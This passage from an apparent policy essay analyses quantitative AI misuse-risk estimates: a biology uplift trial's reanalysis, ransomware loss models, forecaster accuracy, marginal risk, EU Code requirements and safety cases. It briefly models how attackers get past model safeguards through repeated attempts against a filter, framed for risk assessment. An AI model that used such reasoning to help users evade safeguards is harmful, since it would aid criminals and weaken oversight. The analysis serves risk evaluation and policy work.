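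A later reanalysis suggests that the models themselves were an obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. Before starting the manual work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Since 12 people finished the task, the success rate at the manual stage could be as high as 41%, not the 21% that had made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

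The AI models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and the reanalysis reports that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If the novices' main obstacle was poor manual skill, better advice would add little, but if it was bad advice, newer models might help much more. The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, since those who chose correctly were probably more able in general. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be the obvious way to test whether they help more, but no such repeat seems to have appeared yet.

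### What a trial can settle

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the term doesn't specify how the study works, which effect it estimates or the direction of that effect. The laboratory trial estimated the effect of giving AI to untrained people for eight weeks, but a risk model needs the effect on people who have decided to attack someone and may practise for much longer.

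Trials are also slow. According to METR, this one took a team of four over a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out during it. METR proposes holding trials about twice a year to check the benchmark tests that companies run on each model in between. For a risk mapping, such a trial could measure the effect at one capability level, and experts would then have to estimate only how much the next level adds. Murray and colleagues point out that no trial can measure models that don't exist yet, so some extrapolation will always be necessary.

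*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studies AI assistance for a newcomer to capture-the-flag contests and reports signs of faster progress. Even a large trial of this kind would mainly show that people can use AI to solve puzzles. The two groups in SaferAI's pilot disagreed about what such a result would imply.

A more useful trial would have security professionals, half of them using AI, attack replicas of company networks. It would have to be large. In the worked example of a ransomware attack, AI raised the overall success rate from 12% to 18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, the researchers would need about 550 independent attacks in each group. To detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the success rate of a single step, they would need nearly 1,600 in each group. A trial of realistic size could refute a claim that AI triples attackers'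 success rate, but it couldn't check most of the small changes that a risk model multiplies together.

### Comparing the cyber models with real losses

The experts in SaferAI's pilot estimated that a criminal group has a 25% chance of creating and deploying malware without AI, and a 40% to 65% chance with a model that saturates Cybench. The best models now saturate Cybench, so if the experts were right and nothing else changed, groups that use these models should now succeed much more often.

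A full count of 2026 losses won't be available before 2027, and even then it will be hard to interpret. The estimate applies only to groups with full access to such a model. If a fifth of groups have that access, the average chance of success rises from 25% to between 28% and 33%, a relative increase of 12% to 32%. Ransom payments vary so much from year to year that an increase of that size could easily go unnoticed.

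Flat total losses would not refute the experts either. They may have overestimated AI, but criminals may also have been slow to adopt it, developers' safeguards may have worked, or companies may have improved their defences. If losses rose, the cause could be unrelated to AI, such as a new gang or a widespread software flaw.

Better records of individual attacks would help, but each party sees only part of what happened. The victim sees the missing files and the ransom demand, which may not reveal what software the attackers used. The AI developer may have the attackers' conversation with the model but not know whether the attack succeeded. If the criminals run an open model on their own computers, no developer has the conversation. Even a complete record wouldn't show whether the same gang would have succeeded without AI. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of real organisations,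 but this is evidence only of what models can do and doesn't show how much criminals use them.

An analyst could avoid some of these problems by comparing types of attack. In SaferAI's results for the AI of late 2025, data theft with bought passwords has one of the largest increases in the number of attacks, but no increase in the chance of success. The number of ransomware gangs attacking small companies rises, while the number attacking large ones hardly changes. A police crackdown would probably affect both kinds of gang, so a shift towards small victims would be more informative than a rise in the total. The test would still be imperfect because these patterns come from LLM estimators, whose narrow ranges distort some of the results.

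Murray and colleagues say that readers should not treat their results as a forecast of real risk levels in the coming years. This is sensible given the weak inputs, but it makes the models harder to prove wrong, since any mismatch with real losses can be explained by conditions the models were not meant to describe. SaferAI could fix this by publishing a version that forecasts how many attackers will use AI next year, how good their access will be and what losses will result.

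For biological attacks, the final outcome, an epidemic, is too rare to be much use as a check. Rejecting Righetti's estimate of a 1.05% yearly risk at the 5% significance level would take more than 280 years without an epidemic. The number of attempted attacks, an earlier step in his model, is easier to check. His table implies that about 2.6 people a year would attempt an attack without AI and 5.2 with it, so over three years there should be about 8 attempts worldwide without AI or 16 with it. The police would miss some attempts, especially those by people who quietly gave up, but an analyst could still learn something from a count of known plots within a few years.

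### Too low on benchmarks, too high in the laboratory

Expert forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks. AI matched the best team on the Virology Capabilities Test about five years earlier than most participants in the 2025 survey expected. Parry and colleagues also mention that benchmark results in general have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

Parry's panel erred in the opposite direction on the laboratory trial. Before the results were known, its members predicted how many participants would complete the core tasks. The ratios in the last column divide one median by the other:

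| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The superforecasters' estimates came closest to the actual rates, and the virologists' were furthest away. But the virologists' ratio of 1.3 was the closest both to the actual result and to the trial's later estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. An analyst who already has a good baseline needs the ratio, so the superforecasters may not have been the better people to ask. The comparison is rough because there were only 17 virologists.

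The panel's overall ratio of 2.3 also lies within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI roughly doubles the success rate. It does contradict the forecast that 27% of people with AI would succeed.

A risk mapping describes what would happen if a model reached a certain level, so an expert who gets the date wrong can still be right about the effect. But an expert who overestimates how much a model at that level helps people will make the mapping's risk estimates too high. The laboratory forecasts are therefore the more worrying part of the record. Hong and colleagues also cite research in which forecasters, on average, overestimated the effects of treatments in social science experiments.

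Even an excellent record of forecasting benchmark scores would be weak evidence that someone can forecast harm. Forecasters get clear benchmark results within months and can learn from them, but they may never find out whether an estimate of harm was right. Harm also depends on what criminals want and how well their victims defend themselves.

After hearing the trial results, 65 members of the panel gave new forecasts of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Skill at predicting a trial may not extend to predicting an epidemic, so these 15 forecasts do not necessarily deserve more weight.

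The panel also made a forecast that a new trial could test. The median member expects 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the newer models do avoid many of the old mistakes, 7% may be too low.

### Over 10% and 0.3%

Different methods sometimes give similar results. Parry's panel put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of people in a future trial complete the core tasks, and at 1.3% if 50% do, which is about 4.3 times as high. In Righetti's model, changing only the three groups' success at the virology task raises the yearly risk from 0.16% to 0.69%, also a factor of about 4.3. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it is partly a coincidence because the success rates change by different amounts in the two cases. Some of Parry's forecasters may also have read Righetti's report.

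Two other expert studies seem to contradict each other. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its expert panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The two numbers describe very different events:

| | MIT | Forecasting Research Institute |
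|---|---|---|
| Experts | 272 people from 37 countries | A standing panel of AI experts |
| Date | Late 2025 | May–June 2026 |
| Subject | Each of 24 risks separately | All AI-caused catastrophes together |
| Catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm | Death of at least 10% of the world's population |
| Result | 10% or more for 18 risks | 0.3% |

Ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people, 800 times MIT's threshold for deaths. The financial threshold is even easier to reach. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars. If it costs $300 billion a year, AI would have to add only 7% to reach $100 billion over five years, assuming the experts counted many separate attacks together. MIT's definition also includes harms that aren't measured in money or deaths, such as the collapse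 of democratic norms.

The form of the question may have raised MIT's figures too. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no clear opinion who spread it evenly would give catastrophe 20%. Someone asked only for the probability of an extreme event has no list of levels to spread it across. MIT also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the Forecasting Research Institute generally reports medians.

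The panels and assumptions differ as well. GlobeNewswire (2026) describes MIT's participants as specialists in AI risk assessment. They may worry more than other AI experts, perhaps with good reason. The 18 risks come from a scenario in which nobody adds new safeguards. With "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards, five risks remained above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks.

Parry's biological forecast is a fairer comparison with that last category. A yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 1.5% over five years, so the gap is roughly sevenfold instead of more than thirtyfold. MIT's category also covers cyberattacks and other weapons, while Parry's definition sets a lower threshold for deaths (100,000) and a higher one for damage ($1 trillion). These differences in definition could account for most of the remaining gap, but the panels may also disagree about the risk itself. Putting the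 same question to both panels would settle whether they do.

Combining MIT's 18 figures would make the contrast look even worse. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. MIT's researchers warn against this calculation because the categories overlap and can influence one another. One large cyberattack carried out with AI could count under weapons and cyberattacks, under dangerous capabilities, and under several other headings.

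### Unvalidated numbers

If a check can rarely show that an estimate is wrong, a sceptic can fairly ask why anyone should put a number on the risk. In cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues cite Lukošiūtė and Swanda among those who object to judging risk from capability tests alone, because such tests leave out how attackers behave, whom they target and how an attack leads to harm. Swanda also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, an attempt to add these factors.

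The objection still applies in part to SaferAI's method. The risk models include attackers and victims, but their only information about how AI changes an attack is a benchmark level. If criminals mostly lack something that the benchmark doesn't measure, such as reliable partners or a way to launder money, the experts have to guess how AI affects it. Eliciting those guesses more carefully would describe them better, but it wouldn't make the benchmark more relevant.

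Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they republished in 2026. They consider three ways to justify a probability: counting similar past events, as car insurers do; calculating from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts; or, failing both, using subjective judgement. They argue that human extinction through AI has no comparable past events and no adequate theory, so the published probabilities may be only guesses. People give these guesses more authority than they deserve because they associate numbers with careful methods.

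Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is aimed at forecasts of extinction. They say that quantifying forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Ransomware is a much better subject for forecasting than extinction because there are thousands of past cases, but those cases mostly help estimate the baseline. There is no comparable record of what happens when criminals get a model that solves a given security puzzle, so the estimate of uplift depends on subjective judgement, as an extinction forecast does. Righetti's model combines statistics with judgement, and readers can't tell from the final risk estimate how much depends on each.

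SaferAI replies that explicit numbers can be corrected. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that they disagree until one estimates 33% for a step and the other estimates 60%. Murray and colleagues add that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their safety methods, refining them gradually and learning from failures.

The laboratory trial supports this reply. Forecasters had predicted that 27% of novices with AI would succeed. The actual figure was 5.2%, and many forecasters changed their estimates of the risk. If they had predicted only "meaningful uplift", they could have argued indefinitely about whether the trial had contradicted them. But the correction depended on new evidence from the trial. Without such evidence, experts can discuss a number for years and come to agree on it more closely even though it is wrong.

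Parry and colleagues also asked the panel in advance how different trial results would change its forecasts of an outbreak. SaferAI could do the same for each risk factor in its models, and publish which results would change the estimate and by how much. For some factors, such as the number of state hackers who would use AI for espionage, the experts might not be able to name a result that would change their estimate and that someone could realistically obtain. Readers would then know that the estimate is a judgement nobody can currently test.

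## Using the estimates in decisions

Some decisions need only a ranking of the options, and estimates can rank them correctly even if all the figures are too high. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still show the same one of three defences to be the most helpful. Enforcing a limit on risk is more demanding because it depends on the figures themselves, and it may require conservative assumptions and an upper bound.

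### How accurate an estimate has to be

In the worked ransomware example, 60 gangs using AI caused an expected loss of $12 million a year. Suppose a government can pay for better backups, which lower the chance of successful encryption from 50% to 30%, or for faster software updates, which lower the chance of getting in from 66% to 60%. Backups would save $4.8 million a year and updates $1.1 million. Backups would still save more if there were only six gangs, because both savings would shrink by the same proportion. But if each programme costs $2 million a year, backups are worth buying with 60 gangs but would cost more than they save with six.

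The best step to defend may not be the one where AI helps attackers most. Because the model multiplies its factors, a 10% cut in the success rate of any step lowers the total by 10%. The choice therefore depends on how far a defence can lower each step's success rate and how much that defence costs, and the benchmark measures neither.

An estimate can also help someone decide what to test next. Murray and colleagues suggest looking for the largest sources of uncertainty, but a test only helps if its result could change the decision. Suppose the limit is $15 million a year. If the chance of encryption could be from 40% to 60%, the loss is between $9.6 million and $14.4 million, so testing that step more carefully can't change the decision. If there could be from 40 to 110 gangs, the loss is between $8 million and $22 million, so a better count of gangs would be more useful than another cyber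 benchmark.

When a developer compares the risk estimates for two AI models, some errors cancel. For example, if the estimated damage per attack is double the true figure, it inflates both risk estimates by the same factor. An error in one model's estimated capability level does not cancel, and models with different capabilities may get similar scores on a saturated benchmark.

Whether to permit or stop a release depends on the absolute level of risk. An estimate that exceeds the limit despite leaving out many scenarios is a good reason to stop, but one below the limit doesn't show that a release is safe. SaferAI's figures could also be too high, because some of its assumptions raise the total. The cyber report advises against using the exact numbers from its models for decisions at this stage. A release decision therefore shouldn't depend on whether the estimated loss is $12 million or $15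 million, but the models can still help in choosing which defences or tests to examine first.

### From full access to a deployed model

Assuming that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI model raises the total. For a deployed model, the analyst needs the share of attackers who get unrestricted help, either by bypassing the developer's safeguards or by using an equally capable open model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls.

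Let L₀ be the loss without AI and L₁ the loss if every attacker has full access. If a share *s* of attackers would use the open model anyway, and a share *b* of the others get past the safeguards, then

loss added by the release = (1 − s) × b × (L₁ − L₀)

The table uses the ransomware example and assumes that 20% of attackers without an open model get past the safeguards:

| Attackers with an equally capable open model | Loss without the release | Loss with the release | Added by the release |
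|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4.8 million | $6.2 million | $1.4 million |
| 50% | $8.4 million | $9.1 million | $0.7 million |
| 95% | $11.6 million | $11.7 million | $0.07 million |

The loss that a release adds is its *marginal risk*. In the last row, the marginal risk is close to zero because nearly all attackers already have a substitute. The total loss is also highest in that row, so a low marginal risk doesn't mean that the situation is safe.

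Marginal risk can also mislead when several developers rely on it. Suppose two companies are about to release equally capable models without safeguards. Either model alone would raise the loss from $4.8 million to $12 million. If each company treats the other's model as already available, both can claim to add nothing, although together they add $7.2 million.

The substitute also has to be equally good at what the attacker needs. If the best open model would produce a loss of only $9 million, a stronger model could add as much as $3 million. If an equally good open model appears six months after the release, the release still adds risk during those six months.

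The share who get past the safeguards, *b*, is hard to estimate and differs from the share of harmful requests that a filter misses. If a filter misses 2% of requests and the tries are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer may not be enough for an attack, and the developer may close the account first, so the true share could be well below 87%. *b* should also be a share of attempted attacks rather than of gangs. If the 20% of gangs that get through make half of all attempted attacks, *b* is closer to 50%.

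The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to report a similar comparison before release, between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have brought out the model's full ability. The Code also takes substitutes into account in one place. Developers don't have to meet its commitment to protect a model against theft and unauthorised access if the model is less capable than some downloadable model. This makes sense because a thief would gain little, but the Code's other safety commitments still apply.

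### Setting a numerical limit

Decision-makers can compare the estimate for a deployed model with a limit. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. One aircraft would take about 114,000 years of continuous flight to reach a billion hours. At exactly that limit, a fleet that flies 30 million hours a year would average one such failure about every 33 years.

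The aviation limit works partly because a flight hour is a natural unit of exposure. AI has no obvious equivalent. If an AI limit applies to each model, ten models that each just meet it could together create ten times the permitted risk. A yearly limit for all models together avoids this, but someone then has to decide how much of it each developer may use.

Europe's aviation guidance shows how to divide an overall limit. It starts from a limit of one catastrophic accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million flight hours. It then assumes that an aircraft has about 100 failures that could cause such an accident and gives each an equal share, which is one per billion flight hours. The guidance says that the figure of 100 is arbitrary.

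Suppose a regulator allows AI to add $90 million a year to expected losses from cybercrime. The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so the regulator reserves $60 million for everything else and leaves $30 million for the nine, or about $3.3 million each. The ransomware scenario adds $7.2 million, which exceeds its share. But if the other eight add $1 million each, the total is only $15.2 million, about half of what the regulator allows for the nine. The regulator would do better to limit the total and use the equal shares only to decide which scenarios need a closer look. A developer could also get around a fixed limit per scenario by splitting a scenario that exceeds it into two that don't.

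Probabilities of catastrophe can be divided among scenarios in the same way. If the shares add up to 1%, the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens is at most 1%, however closely the scenarios are linked. This doesn't protect against many smaller losses that amount to a catastrophe only when combined.

A government could estimate the size of the losses first and the probabilities later. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Estimating what a given attack would cost is easier than estimating how likely it is, and the result would improve the harm estimate in any risk model.

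### What the EU Code asks for in late 2026

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can choose to follow the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for those models. For each systemic risk, the Code asks developers to write scenarios, model the risk with at least state-of-the-art methods, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can express the estimate as a probability distribution or a range of percentages and euros, but also as a single word such as "moderate", so they can follow the Code without producing a number.

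The Code also calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also include risk estimates. Developers may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable after including a safety margin. The margin must allow for factors such as later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and attackers who get around safeguards. The Code sets no numerical limit, so each developer chooses and justifies its own.

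The margin should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been, but there is little evidence on this. Forecasters overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed in the laboratory trial and underestimated how soon AI would match the best team on the virology benchmark. Two cases are a weak basis for setting margins, though they might suggest that a developer needs a larger margin for the arrival of new capabilities than for their effects.

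The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

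Companies that have signed the Code also meet with the Commission to discuss how to apply it. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes one such meeting, which covered how to forecast when future models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far. At the next meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such data could help estimate quantities that benchmarks don't measure, such as how many people try to misuse a model and how often they get past its safeguards.

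In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave guidance on who inside a company should be responsible for risk. The Code distinguishes between overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This matters for quantitative estimates because the people who want to release a model shouldn't be the only ones who check the figures. The guidance doesn't cover how to calculate the estimates. The EU can now penalise a developer for failing to assess systemic risk, although Jackson and colleagues found that experts don't agree on how to calculate it.

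### Other ways to make the same decision

Suppose a company has to decide whether to release a model that might help ransomware gangs. A capability threshold alone would be the easiest to apply, but it would lead to the same decision whether none of the gangs or 95% of them already have an equally capable open model.

Google DeepMind's approach measures how much AI reduces the resources an attack needs. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, analysed over 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks. They chose seven typical kinds of attack, which they compare to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill, and selected tests for those stages. Murray and colleagues report that a stage counted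 as a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

Suppose an attempt costs the ransomware gangs $50,000, including $30,000 to get into the network, and brings in $40,000 on average. If AI halves the cost of getting in, an attempt costs $35,000 and becomes profitable. Costs can therefore explain why new gangs would start attacking, even if AI doesn't improve their chance of success. But they don't show how many will start or how much their victims will lose.

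The published results also do not measure costs directly. The model tested in 2025, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of 50 challenges. It succeeded 40% of the time at tasks such as avoiding detection, but only about 6% of the time at exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues used such solve rates to suggest where AI might lower costs, so someone still had to judge how much a solved challenge would save a real attacker. The figures are out of date, but they show how the approach can direct defenders towards stages of an attack that other tests neglect.

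Order-of-magnitude bands avoid false precision. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that assessors should use coarse bands for novel or rare events because no data support exact probabilities. Their tool combines the results in a report card that lets readers trace them back to the underlying reasoning and assumptions. Murray and colleagues calculate the probability of a harmful scenario by multiplying the probabilities that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm.

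With tenfold bands, losses of $12 million and $15 million both fall between $10 million and $100 million, which seems right given how uncertain they are. But a rise from $4.8 million to $12 million crosses a boundary, while a much larger rise from $12 million to $90 million does not. Also, if each of the three probabilities is known only to within a factor of ten, their product could vary by a factor of 1,000. Bands are therefore useful for deciding which risks need attention, but less useful for comparing safeguards that each reduce the risk by a third.

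A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company might argue that its model can't help gangs much, or that its safeguards would stop them. Critics can then see which claims they would have to refute. But when safety depends on several claims all being true, each one needs very strong evidence. If there are ten independent claims and the company is 99% sure of each, it can be only about 90% sure that all ten are true. To be 99% sure overall, it would need to be about 99.9% sure of each.

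Safety cases and risk models work well together. Murray and colleagues mention a proposal by Barrett and colleagues for a safety case that combines evidence about threats with evidence about safeguards to estimate the overall risk. A safety case that includes such an estimate seems the best of these options for the ransomware decision. The company would use the estimate to show how much the conclusion depends on the number of gangs or the availability of open models, and the safety case's argument to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

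### The workshop's two leading approaches

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's scenario models with a second approach, which Jackson, Raman and others proposed for setting limits on cyber risk. The second approach uses a Bayesian network to represent the factors that together determine whether an AI-enabled threat crosses a limit, rather than following individual attacks step by step. Crossing the limit could trigger a pause or an audit. The network includes defences, so an analyst can change them and see whether the risk falls back below the limit.

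The network's arrows can't form loops, so it can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. It can also require many estimates, because a factor that depends on ten others, each with two possible values, needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. SaferAI's models need fewer numbers, but they hold defences fixed and cover only the scenarios someone has written.

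The workshop paper suggests that a model for deciding whether risk has crossed a limit should be clearest around that limit, while a model for choosing safeguards should represent how each safeguard works. It doesn't choose between the two approaches, and participants increasingly agreed that the field will need several models, as climate science does. This seems sensible, but people who developed each approach helped write the paper, so it isn't an independent comparison. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they all use the same benchmark and the same experts.

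Workshop participants thought that the organisation that helps a developer build a risk model should not also audit it. They wanted developers to share general findings widely but dangerous details only with trusted bodies. They also generally preferred to update a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI, instead of only on fixed dates. This would require modellers to record the assumption and evidence behind each number. Participants did not settle how accurate a risk model has to be before anyone may rely on it.

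### A checklist for a published estimate

1. What exactly does the number measure? Check the harm, the period, and whether it is an average loss or the chance of a loss above some amount.
2. Which scenarios does it cover, and how much of the domain do they leave out?
3. How old are the baseline data, and could the attackers in them already have used AI?
4. Which test result does the estimate depend on? Check whether the benchmark is saturated and whether it tests the skills that the scenario requires.
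5. Who made the estimates? Look for the number of people or language models, their individual answers, and signs that they influenced one another.
6. Is the headline figure a mean or a median, and would it change much without the highest answer?
7. Does it assume full access to the model? If not, look for evidence on how many attackers get past the safeguards.
8. Does it give the total risk or only what this release adds? If only the latter, find out which substitutes it counts as already available.
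9. Which input could reverse the decision if it moved within its plausible range?
10. What observation would change the estimate, and has anyone tried to make it?
11. Who checked the work, and do they benefit from the release?
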